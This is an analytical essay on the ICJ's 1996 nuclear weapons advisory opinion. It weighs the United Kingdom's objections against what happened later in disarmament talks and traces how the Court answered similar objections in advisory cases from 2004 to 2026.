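The United Kingdom objected to every possible answer, which looks suspicious, but some questions are better left alone, and it gave a separate reason for each answer. Its mistake was to compare giving an opinion with never having been asked for one. The Court could only answer or refuse, and a refusal would have left dozens of conflicting legal statements on the public record. It might also have started a debate about why the judges had declined to answer. The issue was also public before the request, because the Assembly had been declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal since 1961.

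The second British prediction was that a finding that nuclear weapons could sometimes be lawful might weaken other states' reasons to renounce them. Yet the United Kingdom asked the judges to make that finding if they answered the question. Lawyers often, and properly, argue in the alternative like this. But the nuclear powers had also defended the legality of their weapons in public for years, so if such claims encourage proliferation, these governments had already encouraged it to some extent. The Court's agreement would have carried more weight than their statements, but the United Kingdom gave no reason to think that the additional damage would be large.

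If the Court refused every question whose answer might disturb negotiations, it would also have to turn away questions about fisheries, refugees or trade. Governments are negotiating about most serious international problems at any given time, and vague law often makes it easier for them to compromise. The Charter lets the Assembly ask about "any legal question", with no exception for subjects under negotiation. The United Kingdom itself had praised the 1948 opinion on new UN members for helping to break a diplomatic deadlock.

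To avoid this result, the United Kingdom had to show that nuclear negotiations were special. Nobody disputed that they were unusually important, but it is less obvious that they were unusually fragile, since the parties had extended the NPT without a vote while the request was pending.

The Court left open whether the use of nuclear weapons would be lawful in extreme self-defence, which was neither of the two answers the United Kingdom had considered. The British warning about distraction applies better to this answer than to a clear one, because an ambiguous opinion gives negotiators more to argue about. Egypt had hoped the Court would end the legal debate, and the opinion did not do so.

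### Who should have to prove a forecast

Lyell told the judges that "it is for those who seek an opinion" to show what good it would do. Under the Court's test, however, a state that wants a refusal has to provide a compelling reason, so the Court answers if the predictions on both sides are equally uncertain. Paragraph 17 depends on this presumption in favour of answering, because without it such predictions would be no more reason to answer than to refuse.

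A critic could object that the stakes were too high for such a rule, and that perhaps the judges should have declined if there was even a small chance that an opinion would wreck nuclear disarmament. But caution is a clear guide only when the danger lies mostly on one side. If Egypt was right, a refusal would have prolonged a legal dispute that was making disarmament harder. The judges could not estimate the probability of either harm, and they could not tell from the size of the stakes which mistake would be worse.

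Another reason to place the burden on the objecting states is that they could partly make their own forecast come true. A nuclear power that predicts the collapse of negotiations can cause it by walking out. If the Court treated such a prediction as a compelling reason, a threat to leave would work as a veto, and states have no veto over advisory opinions. But no one can prove a forecast with certainty, so it would be unreasonable to demand that.

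A workable standard would require the objecting state to name the negotiation in danger, explain which part of it depends on leaving the law unclear, and offer some evidence besides its own intentions. The United Kingdom named the negotiations but did little to meet the other two requirements. Even a well-supported objection might justify only a delay. If the judges had believed that an opinion would endanger a test-ban treaty a few months from completion, they could have waited until it was finished to answer. They gave their opinion in July 1996, before the talks had finished, and the Assembly adopted the treaty that September.

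## What happened to disarmament talks after the opinion

The United Kingdom had predicted walkouts if the Court ruled against nuclear weapons, proliferation if it ruled in their favour, and distracted negotiators in either case. Because the Court did not clearly rule either way, later events are a fair test of the warning about distraction but only a rough test of the other two predictions.

No government appears to have left a treaty or a negotiation because of the opinion. The states that left nuclear agreements in the following years gave other reasons. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and North Korea blamed American hostility when it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003.

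### The test ban treaty

The test ban nearly failed six weeks after the opinion, much as the objecting states had feared. On 20 August 1996 India vetoed the draft treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, partly because the nuclear powers would not accept a timetable for eliminating their weapons.

But India had made this demand long before the Court ruled. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, India submitted three papers in the first week of the Conference's 1996 session that tied the treaty to a disarmament timetable. In *Statement Re*, India's foreign minister, Inder Kumar Gujral (1996), told parliament that by 26 June, twelve days before the opinion, India had announced that it would not join the treaty and had withdrawn its stations from the treaty's monitoring network. A clause that India liked even less was added to the draft on 28 June. IPS, a news agency,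 reported that the treaty could not take effect until 44 states, including India, had ratified it.

India also complained that the treaty allowed the nuclear powers to keep improving their weapons through non-explosive tests. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it simply wanted to keep its nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996). Neither explanation for India's position depends on the Court's opinion.

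India had good reason to use the opinion if it thought that would help. In a written statement to the Court, it had asked the judges to confirm that using nuclear weapons was illegal, and they had just found unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament. Yet Gujral did not mention the Court when he explained the veto to parliament on 26 August. Nor did two Indian ambassadors at a press conference on 11 September, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996). Indian diplomats made many other statements that summer, and some may have cited the opinion. But India had decided to refuse before the Court gave its opinion.

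The American position moved in the opposite direction from the one the warnings would suggest. On 26 July, eighteen days after the opinion, President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would support the draft "without change", as an American representative told the Conference on Disarmament a few days later. After India's veto, Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. At least one delegate mentioned the opinion that day, using it to call for further disarmament. According to the United Nations record, the delegate praised a non-aligned programme for eliminating nuclear weapons and a report by the Canberra Commission, an expert panel appointed by Australia, and noted that both had appeared a month after the Court's ruling.

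The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not taken effect. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said in September 1996 that his country could not sign while India kept its nuclear option (IPS, 1996). The US Senate refused to approve ratification in 1999.

### The fissile material talks

The Conference on Disarmament had agreed on a mandate for these negotiations in March 1995, but they had not begun by the time of the hearings, and the opinion did not get them started. The disarmament analyst Rebecca Johnson (1997) reported in *First Committee Gives Little Hope of Resolving Disarmament Gridlock* that in November 1997 supporters of the treaty lacked the backing to table an Assembly resolution on it for the third year running, and that they feared a split vote would undermine the consensus of 1993. They had therefore already lacked that backing in 1995, the year before the Court ruled.

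Austria came closest to reporting the kind of harm the United Kingdom had predicted. In November 1996 the First Committee considered a resolution that followed up on the opinion by calling for negotiations on a treaty to ban and eliminate nuclear weapons. Austria abstained, partly because the wording might be read as "endorsing the arguments that have delayed negotiations" on fissile material, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd Meeting* (1996). Some non-aligned states wanted the nuclear powers to accept talks on complete disarmament before the Conference worked on narrower measures, and a resolution that invoked the Court might have encouraged them.

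However, Austria was criticising the resolution, and it said it fully agreed with the Court's finding on the duty to negotiate. The arguments that worried Austria were also older than the opinion. India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, said at the September press conference that India had been asking for a committee on nuclear disarmament since 1993. She added that India no longer saw fissile material as the main problem, because so much of it already existed.

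### START II

The US Senate approved START II in January 1996, but the Russian parliament did not approve it until April 2000. Russian legislators objected to NATO's expansion and put off votes during the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 and the Kosovo war of 1999. When they finally approved the treaty, they made its entry into force depend on American approval of agreements linked to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Senate never approved those agreements. In June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

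The opinion played no obvious role in these talks. After it was issued in July 1996, the United States and Russia went on planning deeper cuts, and in March 1997 they agreed in Helsinki on the outline of a START III treaty. In December 1997 the UN General Assembly endorsed their talks in a resolution passed by 161 votes to none, with all five nuclear powers in favour.

### The NPT review meetings

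The parties to the NPT met in 1997, 1998 and 1999 to prepare for a review conference in 2000. These meetings achieved little, and the 1998 meeting ended without agreed recommendations after disputes over Israel's nuclear programme and other issues. But no state left the treaty in this period, and Brazil joined it in 1998.

The 2000 conference went much better. The parties adopted by consensus a final document in which the five nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. It also listed thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, one of which called for regular reports on how states were carrying out Article VI, "recalling" the Court's opinion of 8 July 1996. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had all warned the judges that an opinion might harm such talks, but they accepted this reference to it in one of the most ambitious disarmament texts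 the NPT's parties had ever agreed on.

Falk's 1997 forecast in *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* fits this outcome fairly well. He expected the opinion to have no discernible effect on the nuclear powers' behaviour in the near future, but thought it would strengthen non-nuclear states' bargaining position on Article VI. A group of seven such states, including Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden, negotiated the undertaking with the nuclear powers. All four had supported an Assembly resolution on the opinion in 1997.

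Still, the non-nuclear states might have won the undertaking without the Court. They had accepted the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995, and by 2000 they wanted something in return. The reference to the opinion shows that negotiators found the opinion acceptable and perhaps useful, but it does not show that the opinion changed what the nuclear powers were willing to promise. The promise did not last very well either. The United States backed away from several of the thirteen steps, and the next review conference, in 2005, then failed.

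States have also used the opinion outside the NPT meetings. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued India, the United Kingdom and Pakistan over their alleged failure to negotiate disarmament. Its application against India opens with the 1996 opinion (International Court of Justice, 2014). The Court dismissed all three cases in 2016 without deciding whether the defendants had broken the law. The preamble to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons repeats the Court's wording on the duty to negotiate.

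### Arguments over what the Court had meant

Of the objectors' warnings, the one about distraction came closest to being right. On 14 November 1996 the First Committee voted on Malaysia's resolution. One paragraph underlined the Court's finding that states have a duty to negotiate disarmament, and the next called on them to fulfil it by starting talks in 1997 on a nuclear weapons convention. Delegates immediately disagreed about what the opinion said.

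France told the committee that, according to the opinion, the use of nuclear weapons "may be considered lawful" in exceptional cases of self-defence, and concluded that the opinion was fully compatible with French policy. Russia complained that the sponsors had left out that the Court had found no law that "in any way prohibited" nuclear weapons. Both overstated their case, since the Court had found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful and had not decided whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence.

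The sponsors were selective too. The Court had not set a date for negotiations, chosen a forum or said that disarmament required a single treaty. Belgium, speaking for the Netherlands and Luxembourg as well, called the opinion "indivisible" and objected to the use of one paragraph from it. The United Kingdom said that the resolution politicised the Court. Germany voted against the resolution but praised the opinion as "thorough and balanced", although it had asked the judges not to give one. (It had also told them that governments would use an opinion against each other, and on this it was right.)

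Malaysia introduced a similar resolution a year later, and the United States explained its opposition before the committee voted. The American delegate stressed that the Court's opinion was advisory and said that the sponsors had misrepresented it by trying to turn it into a "legal edict" requiring immediate multilateral negotiations. The delegate also said that they had quoted Article VI without its reference to "general and complete disarmament", which made it look as if only the nuclear powers had obligations. The duty to bring negotiations to a conclusion, the delegate said, added nothing to Article VI, because negotiating in good faith already involves seeking a successful result.

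The delegate correctly stressed that the opinion was advisory, but Article VI itself binds the United States. The delegate's last point also described the Court's finding too narrowly. In paragraph 99 of its opinion, the Court described an obligation "to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament. A government that negotiates honestly for decades without success has met the American standard, but probably not the Court's.

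The votes show where governments disagreed. The first year's figures come from a United Nations press release (1996), and the second year's come from Johnson. Each entry lists the votes for and against in the full Assembly, then the abstentions.

| Text | December 1996 | December 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph on the duty to negotiate disarmament | 139–7–20 | 152–5–6 |
| Paragraph calling for talks on a nuclear weapons convention | 110–27–29 | 106–34–24 |
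| Resolution as a whole | 115–22–32 | 116–26–24 |

Support for the Court's finding grew, but support for the conclusion the sponsors drew from it fell slightly. The United Kingdom, under a new government, moved from opposing the paragraph on the duty to abstaining, though it gave the same reason both times. Russia moved from abstaining to voting against it. In 1997 most NATO members voted for that paragraph but against the resolution as a whole.

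Governments argued about the opinion mostly in a committee that passes recommendations, and there is little sign that this took time away from drafting a treaty. On 10 December 1996 the Assembly adopted 45 disarmament resolutions in one afternoon, and Johnson wrote that many such texts had become "traditional furniture". The American delegates said in both years that Malaysia's resolution was not really about the opinion, because it repeated older calls for talks on eliminating nuclear weapons. If they were right, the committee would have had much the same argument without the Court.

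### Other explanations for the deadlock

The Conference on Disarmament has not completed a treaty since the test ban text of 1996. The most immediate reason is that its members made talks on one subject depend on talks on another, and any member could block the whole programme of work. In 1997 non-aligned states wanted talks on nuclear disarmament with a timetable, which the Western nuclear powers refused. The United States wanted to negotiate on landmines, but many non-aligned states resisted, fearing it would push nuclear disarmament aside. Johnson also reported growing concern about weapons in space and American pressure to weaken the limits on missile defence.

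The nuclear tests by India and Pakistan in May 1998 badly set back non-proliferation but had a mixed effect on the Geneva talks. Under pressure, both countries dropped their resistance to fissile material negotiations, and the Conference set up a committee that August. It met for only a few weeks. In 1999 the members could not agree to revive it, largely because China wanted parallel negotiations on space weapons, in response to American missile defence plans, and the United States refused. From 2009 Pakistan was the main obstacle, because it feared that a ban on new production would leave India with permanently larger stocks.

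These explanations account for the timing better than the opinion does. A dispute over missile defence can explain why talks that began in 1998 stopped in 1999, while an opinion from 1996 cannot easily explain either event. The tests are weak evidence for the British warning that a partly favourable ruling would encourage proliferation. India and Pakistan had refused to give up their nuclear options before the Court ruled, and both cited threats from their neighbours to justify the tests.

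The opinion could still have made the deadlock slightly worse. Johnson called it the "springboard" for the demand for a nuclear weapons convention, and India and Pakistan were among the states that spoke favourably of the opinion or of such a convention in 1997. A government that believes the law is on its side may be slower to compromise. Diplomats rarely give all their reasons in public, so their silence about the Court does not rule out that possibility. Too many other things changed in the late 1990s to isolate the opinion's effect.

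If the opinion had hardened or softened positions much, however, votes on older disputes should have shifted. The non-aligned states' regular resolution calling for nuclear disarmament within a fixed time is a useful example because it did not depend on the Court. It passed by 110 votes to 39 in 1996 and by 109 to 39 in 1997. In October 2000, the First Committee approved that year's version, again with 39 votes against (United Nations, 2000). This is a crude measure, since a government can change its negotiating position without changing its vote, but it suggests that the opinion left the main dispute roughly unchanged.

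Egypt's forecast that an opinion would help the talks, which assumed a clear finding of illegality, was therefore no more accurate than Britain's. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1997), a resolution that referred to the opinion in its preamble, again asked the Conference to start negotiating a ban on the use of nuclear weapons, but the Conference never did.

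Nuclear arms control is in worse condition in 2026 than when the Court ruled. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia had already abandoned their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023. Negotiations on fissile material have still not begun. The NPT review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document. The 2017 prohibition treaty has been in force since 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. In October 2025 the United States abstained on a resolution about steps towards a world without nuclear weapons, citing "policy differences", including over the resolution's references to gender and the UN's development goals (*Explanation of vote*, 2025).

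## The same objections in advisory cases from 2004 to 2026

Between July 2004 and May 2026, the International Court of Justice gave eight advisory opinions and refused no request. In seven of these cases, at least one of the states or organisations that submitted views raised an objection much like those of 1995. The exception, in 2012, concerned a UN agency employee's contract.

The table covers six of the seven. Those six dealt with the wall that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia, Britain's separation of the Chagos islands from Mauritius, Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, climate change, and the right to strike under a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO).

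| Case | Objection | The Court's answer | Vote on replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (2004) | Too abstract | The Court may answer any legal question, "abstract or otherwise" (para. 40) | 14–1 |
| Wall (2004) | Political | A question can be both legal and political (para. 41) | 14–1 |
| Wall (2004) | No use to the Assembly | The Court cannot replace the Assembly's view with its own (para. 62) | 14–1 |
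| Wall (2004) | Harmful to peace talks | It is not clear how an opinion would influence them (para. 53) | 14–1 |
| Kosovo (2010) | Political motives | The sponsors' motives do not matter (para. 33) | 9–5 |
| Kosovo (2010) | No use to the Assembly | The Assembly decides what it needs (para. 34) | 9–5 |
| Kosovo (2010) | Bad political consequences | The Court cannot substitute its own forecast (para. 35) | 9–5 |
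| Chagos (2019) | No use to the Assembly | The Assembly decides what it needs (para. 76) | 12–2 |
| Palestinian territory (2024) | No use to the Assembly | The Assembly decides what it needs (para. 37) | 14–1 |
| Palestinian territory (2024) | Harmful to negotiations | The Court cannot speculate (para. 40) | 14–1 |
| Climate change (2025) | Judges would have to legislate | The Court states existing law (para. 48) | Unanimous |
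| Right to strike (2026) | Harmful to dialogue in the ILO | The Court should not guess at the effects (para. 35) | Unanimous |

The judges took many of these answers directly from the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. In the strike case they cited the 2024 opinion, which had quoted the 1996 one.

### How the 1996 answers hardened

The International Court of Justice's answer to the objection that an opinion could harm negotiations has changed the most. In 1996 the Court had heard opposite forecasts and saw no evident criteria for choosing between them, which left open the possibility that a state with better evidence could persuade it. The Kosovo opinion, *Accordance with International Law of the Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010), left the requesting body to assess an opinion's political consequences as well as its usefulness.

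The International Court of Justice was blunter in its *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024), where it called the effect on negotiations "a matter of conjecture" and said that it "cannot speculate about the effects of its opinion", though it began that passage with "In the present circumstances". The Court's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) has no such qualification. When one participant warned that an opinion would endanger the dialogue between employers and workers, the Court replied that "in any event" it was not its job to engage in conjecture.

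A remark about the evidence in one case has thus become almost a rule about what judges may consider. This is hard to reconcile with how the Court handles requests for urgent measures in lawsuits, where the judges must decide whether there is a real risk of irreparable harm. They did so in January 2024, when they ordered Israel to enable aid to reach Gaza. Governments' reactions to a legal opinion are harder to predict, but that is a reason to demand strong evidence of harm, and the Court now seems unwilling to consider any.

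By 1996 it was already close to a rule that the General Assembly decides for itself whether an advisory opinion would be useful. In 2024 one participant revived Judge Oda's complaint that the Assembly did not need advice and only wanted the Court to confirm what the Assembly had already concluded. The International Court of Justice replied by quoting paragraph 16 of the nuclear weapons opinion, but it also noted that the Assembly had referred to its own responsibilities for the Palestinian question. The judges probably would not have mentioned this if the Assembly's word were always enough, so they may still look for a link between a question and the work of the body that asks it.

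Other participants in 2024 called the questions biased for assuming that Israel was violating international law. The Court answered in paragraph 49 that it can interpret or reformulate a question, and that it would determine for itself whether there were any violations before considering their consequences. This would have been a good reply to Oda's complaint in 1996 that the Assembly's question had its answer built in, because it shows how judges can accept a question without accepting its premise.

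The objection to political questions returned in stronger language in *Obligations of Israel in Relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), the International Court of Justice's October opinion on Israel's duties towards UN agencies and other aid providers. One participant said that the request "weaponizes" the judicial process. The judges treated this as an allegation of abuse of process, which the Court has never upheld in a lawsuit, and found no basis for it. They did not decide whether a state can make such an allegation in advisory proceedings. On the political nature of the case, they cited paragraph 13 of the 1996 opinion and said that their 2024 answers applied again.

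Participants now rarely object that a question is abstract, but they still argue that the Court lacks the facts it needs. In the wall case, Judge Thomas Buergenthal cast the only vote against replying, for this reason. The Court still applies a real test to this objection. In paragraph 46 of the 2024 opinion, it asked whether it had enough information to reach a judicial conclusion on any disputed facts that mattered, and said it would make that assessment itself. In August 2025, more than three months after the hearings in the case about aid, the judges wrote to the UN, Israel and Palestine to ask what had happened to supplies in Gaza since May. The 1996 majority had hoped to avoid inquiring into complicated facts.

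These cases are only partly comparable with the nuclear one, because the facts about Gaza existed and somebody could supply them, while nobody could have supplied the facts of a future nuclear strike.

### The judges who would not have answered in Kosovo

In October 2008 the Assembly asked whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was in accordance with international law. The UN had administered the territory since 1999 under Security Council resolution 1244. Five of the fourteen judges voted against replying: Peter Tomka, Abdul Koroma, Kenneth Keith, Mohamed Bennouna and Leonid Skotnikov. If three more judges had sided with them, the Court would have used its discretion to refuse a request for the first time.

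Keith, Bennouna and Skotnikov all objected that the General Assembly was the wrong body to request the Kosovo opinion. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Skotnikov* called the case anomalous because the answer depended entirely on how the Court interpreted a decision of another UN organ, the Security Council. The judges had to determine whether the declaration of independence had breached the Council's arrangements for Kosovo. Skotnikov wrote that in earlier cases the Court had thought it important to stress that it was advising the requesting body about its own decisions, as in the 1971 opinion on Namibia, which the Security Council had requested.

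*Dissenting opinion of Judge Bennouna* states that, before its Kosovo request, the General Assembly had never sought an advisory opinion on a question that was not, as such, on its agenda. It had dealt with Kosovo mainly by approving money for the UN mission there, while the Security Council had handled the substance for about ten years. Bennouna thought it hazardous for the Court to reply.

This is a stronger version of the United Kingdom's 1995 argument that the important work on nuclear weapons was happening outside the Assembly. That argument was weak because the Assembly had a long record of its own on nuclear weapons, whereas it had no such record on Kosovo.

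Keith (2010), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Keith*, also questioned the test. He concluded that the Court should have refused to answer, although he then voted with the majority on the answer. He linked the Court's strong inclination to reply to the requesting body's interest in the question. In a case like this one, he wrote, a label such as "compelling reasons" should not "unduly" hamper the Court's discretion. On his approach, the duty to answer is weaker when the requesting body has little need of the answer, and judges can decline without finding an extraordinary obstacle.

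The majority replied in paragraph 47 that the Assembly can get an answer in which it has a "legitimate interest" even if that answer depends partly on a Security Council decision. The Court quoted this paragraph again in 2024. The UN Charter supports the majority's conclusion, since it allows the Assembly to ask "any legal question" and does not exclude questions about the Council's decisions. The dissenters' view also had a practical problem, since if only the Council could ask, probably nobody would have, because its permanent members disagreed about Kosovo.

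But the majority conceded something to Keith by using the phrase "legitimate interest". If the Assembly alone decides whether it needs an opinion, the judges had no obvious reason to discuss its interest. The majority seems to have applied a mild form of his test and found that the Assembly met it. That would also explain why the Court mentioned the Assembly's responsibilities in the 2024 case.

Bernardo Sepúlveda-Amor (2010), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sepúlveda-Amor*, took almost the opposite view to Keith's. He argued that the Court shares in the UN's responsibility for peace and security, and so has a duty to answer legal questions about situations in which the Security Council has used its binding powers. He thought the Council's involvement made a reply more important, whereas Skotnikov saw it as a reason for the Court to stay out.

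The majority limited the risks of replying by answering narrowly. It found that the declaration had not violated international law, but it did not decide whether Kosovo had become a state. In his essay on the nuclear opinion, Richard Falk had welcomed the Court's willingness to answer. In *The Kosovo Advisory Opinion* (2011), he noted that people who want the Court to rule on as little as possible would applaud the narrow answer, while others would think it too deferential to governments. He also thought the Court had behaved in a "somewhat political manner", because it had unexpectedly validated the declaration while trying to prevent wider effects.

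### The Oslo framework and the 2024 opinion

In the 1990s Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the Oslo Accords, which set out how they would negotiate and left the hardest subjects, including Jerusalem, settlements and borders, for later talks on a permanent agreement. In December 2022 the Assembly asked the Court about the legal consequences of Israel's prolonged occupation and settlement of Palestinian territory. Some participants objected that an opinion would interfere with the Oslo process and deepen the disagreement between the two sides. Others replied that legal guidance was more necessary because the talks had stalled for years.

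The objection was more specific than the one the United Kingdom had made about nuclear weapons, because the objectors could name a negotiation and the subjects that the parties had agreed to settle between themselves. A ruling on settlements might well make a compromise harder, because one side could refuse to accept less than its legal rights.

The objecting states had more trouble showing that an opinion would change much. The Court had already found in 2004 that the settlements breached international law, so the legal question was largely settled, and no negotiations were taking place that an opinion could disturb. The judges could have rejected the objection for either reason. Instead, in paragraph 40 of the 2024 opinion, they called the effect conjecture and quoted paragraph 17 of the nuclear weapons opinion, where the Court had given the same reply to a vaguer objection.

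Some participants made the related argument that the Security Council has primary responsibility for peace and had endorsed a framework for negotiations, and that an opinion requested by the Assembly might interfere with that framework. A few urged the International Court of Justice only to word its answer so that it left the framework intact, not to refuse the request. The Court replied in paragraphs 41 to 43 that primary responsibility is not exclusive responsibility, and that the Charter lets the Assembly discuss any question of international peace. It referred back to its refusal to speculate when it addressed the effect on the framework.

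Vice-President Julia Sebutinde cast the only vote against replying. She thought that the Court lacked balanced information and that its opinion could jeopardise the agreed framework for negotiations. Three judges who voted to reply shared part of her concern. The *Joint opinion of Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu* criticised the Court for giving little weight to the Security Council resolutions that had, since 1967, built up a legal framework for ending the conflict. They thought this legal framework should have affected what the Court said about the law, and they disagreed with its conclusion that Israel's presence in the territory was itself unlawful.

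Their position is more persuasive than Sebutinde's on this point. If the parties have agreed on how to settle a dispute, judges can read that agreement and decide its legal effect. This is ordinary legal work, and it doesn't require judges to predict how an opinion will affect the talks.

We can learn little from later events about who was right. In September 2024 the Assembly demanded that Israel end its unlawful presence within twelve months, and Israel did not comply. But the war in Gaza had begun in October 2023, and we cannot separate the advisory opinion's effect on the prospects for negotiation from the war's.

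### Climate change: a broad question that nobody asked the Court to refuse

The climate case is the closest parallel to the nuclear one. In March 2023 the Assembly asked what obligations states have to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, for present and future generations, and what the legal consequences are when states cause significant harm. The question concerned every state and effects decades into the future. Governments had been negotiating on climate change almost continuously since the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC).

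The campaigns behind the two requests were also similar. Law students in the Pacific had the idea in 2019, according to Northeastern University's legal commentary *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*. They persuaded their own governments first, and Vanuatu then led a group of states that took the proposal to the Assembly.

Yet no state appears to have asked the International Court of Justice to decline. The Court dealt with its discretion in six short paragraphs of the climate opinion. The only objection it recorded was one participant's concern that the judges might take on a legislative role, which it answered by quoting paragraph 18 of the nuclear weapons opinion. It mentioned no claim that a reply would be useless to the Assembly or would damage the climate negotiations.

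Several things probably explain this. The request had 132 co-sponsors and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, so a government that asked the judges to refuse would have been opposing a decision it had just let through. The drafters also named the main treaties and principles they had in mind, including the UN Charter, the Paris Agreement of 2015 and the law of the sea convention. France had complained in 1995 that the nuclear question named no treaty or branch of law. After the wall, Kosovo and Chagos cases, government lawyers must also have known that a request to decline would probably fail.

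Governments that disliked the question had a more promising argument, which was that the climate treaties should take precedence in defining what states must do. Some high-emitting countries argued this before the Court, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's report *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). If the judges had agreed, the opinion would have added little to texts that these governments had negotiated themselves, which would have protected the negotiations much as a refusal to answer would. The Court rejected the argument and relied on customary law, human rights law and the law of the sea as well as the treaties.

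When the Court discussed its discretion in 2025, it observed (paragraph 47) that the number of co-sponsors and the adoption without a vote underscored states' interest in having the question considered. This fits badly with its position in 1996, when it refused to take any account of how the votes on a request were distributed. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because the Court did not say in 2025 that broad support was necessary. But an objecting state could reasonably ask why narrow support should not weigh against a reply if the Court mentions wide support as a point in favour.

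The climate opinion also shows how judges can answer a broad question without knowing the facts of every case. The International Court of Justice held that the ordinary rules on state responsibility can apply even when many states have contributed to the damage. It left for later cases the question of whether a particular state's conduct caused a particular harm, and said that the consequences of a breach would depend on the breach and the kind of harm. In the nuclear case, the Court could have described what it left undecided in much the same way, as a list of facts for a later court to establish. Its statement that it could not decide on extreme self-defence was harder to use because the Court did not say which facts would have settled the matter.

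### The Assembly's follow-up in May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/263, which welcomed the climate opinion and called on states to comply with the obligations the Court had identified. The vote was 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions. IISD listed the eight opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General for a report in 2027 on ways to advance compliance, and put the subject on its provisional agenda for 2028.

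The objections missing from the Court's account of the case appeared in this debate. According to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, the American delegate said that the United States had never supported asking for an opinion. The delegate called the Court's conclusions non-binding and complained that the sponsors treated them as "irrefutably authoritative". The delegate also argued that the climate treaties are the only source of states' climate obligations, and that the Court was wrong to find a wider legal duty to prevent significant harm to the global climate. Such a duty, in the delegate's view, would interfere with each state's right to run its own energy policy.

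The United States also warned that the resolution would encroach on and duplicate the existing climate negotiations. This objection is similar to, but milder than, the claim that an opinion would harm disarmament talks. Saudi Arabia, which considers the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement the proper place to determine states' responsibilities, regretted that the text had divided the membership and prevented a consensus. Kuwait objected to the new agenda item, partly because the UN was trying to cut costs.

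Vanuatu had tried to prevent such complaints when it introduced the draft. Its delegate said that the resolution did not reopen or compete with the climate treaties and did not assign responsibility to any state. The delegate also described four months of drafting and eleven rounds of consultations.

As in the First Committee in 1996, governments accused each other of quoting the Court selectively. Algeria said the draft dwelt on cutting emissions and left out the finance that rich countries owe poorer ones. It proposed adding language from the Paris Agreement. The United States thought the draft omitted the Court's caveat that countries take on greater responsibilities as they develop. The small island states liked much of what the amendments proposed but opposed all of them because any change might undo the compromise. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait withdrew two amendments after Vanuatu moved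 to have all four considered as a package, and the Assembly rejected the other two.

The quarrel in the Assembly took up a lot of diplomatic time but did not change the climate treaties. Ten months is too short to judge the opinion's effect on climate negotiations. The American retreat from those negotiations is not evidence of harm, because President Trump had ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, six months before the Court gave its opinion.

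The follow-up is better evidence that the opinion was useful to the body that requested it. The Assembly used the Court's findings to decide what to request from the Secretary-General and what to discuss later. Northeastern University gave more weight to the vote, arguing that states signal that they accept a non-binding opinion as an accurate statement of the law when they endorse it. That is plausible for many of the 141, but some may have voted in favour out of solidarity with the island states without agreeing with every finding. Votes on such resolutions also depend heavily on the subject. Iran spoke in favour of the nuclear request in 1994 but voted against this resolution.

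### Whether the Court could still refuse

The Court still says in every opinion that it has the discretion to decline to give one. For the objections that the nuclear powers raised in 1995, that discretion is close to a formality. The Court has rejected each of them several times. It answers two of them by saying that the Assembly decides whether an opinion would be useful and that the Court does not speculate about an opinion's effects. Those answers hardly depend on the facts of the case.

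Those who think the Court should answer almost automatically rely on its position as the UN's principal judicial organ and on its old principle, repeated in 2024, that it should normally reply. There is also a practical argument that a small state unable to bring a powerful one before the Court may be able to win a vote in the Assembly, and that it would be unfair if the judges could then refuse to answer for loosely defined reasons.

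The critics reply that a power to refuse gives no protection if nobody expects the Court to use it. Keith objected to the label "compelling reasons" on similar grounds, because judges who start from such a demanding test will rarely weigh how much the requesting body needs an answer. Judge Joan Donoghue would have declined to give an opinion in the Chagos case because Britain had not consented, according to an article in JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers. The Court still recognises lack of consent as a possible ground for refusal but has not found it decisive in any of these cases.

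Oda feared that the nuclear opinion would bring the Court many more general questions, but this did not happen over the next thirty years as a whole. After July 1996 the Court gave six opinions at the Assembly's request, or one every five years, compared with about one every four years before. However, it gave four opinions between July 2024 and May 2026. Three of them were for the Assembly, and one was on the environment, a subject Oda had mentioned. If that pace continues, his concern about the judges' time will look more reasonable than it did in 1996.

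The Court could still refuse a request on grounds that the judges assess for themselves. They could find that they lack essential facts, or that the question has no real connection to the requesting body's work. The five votes against replying in Kosovo are the best evidence that a majority could one day form on the second ground. But most of the judges who cast them have since left the Court, and it replied unanimously in both the climate and the strike cases.

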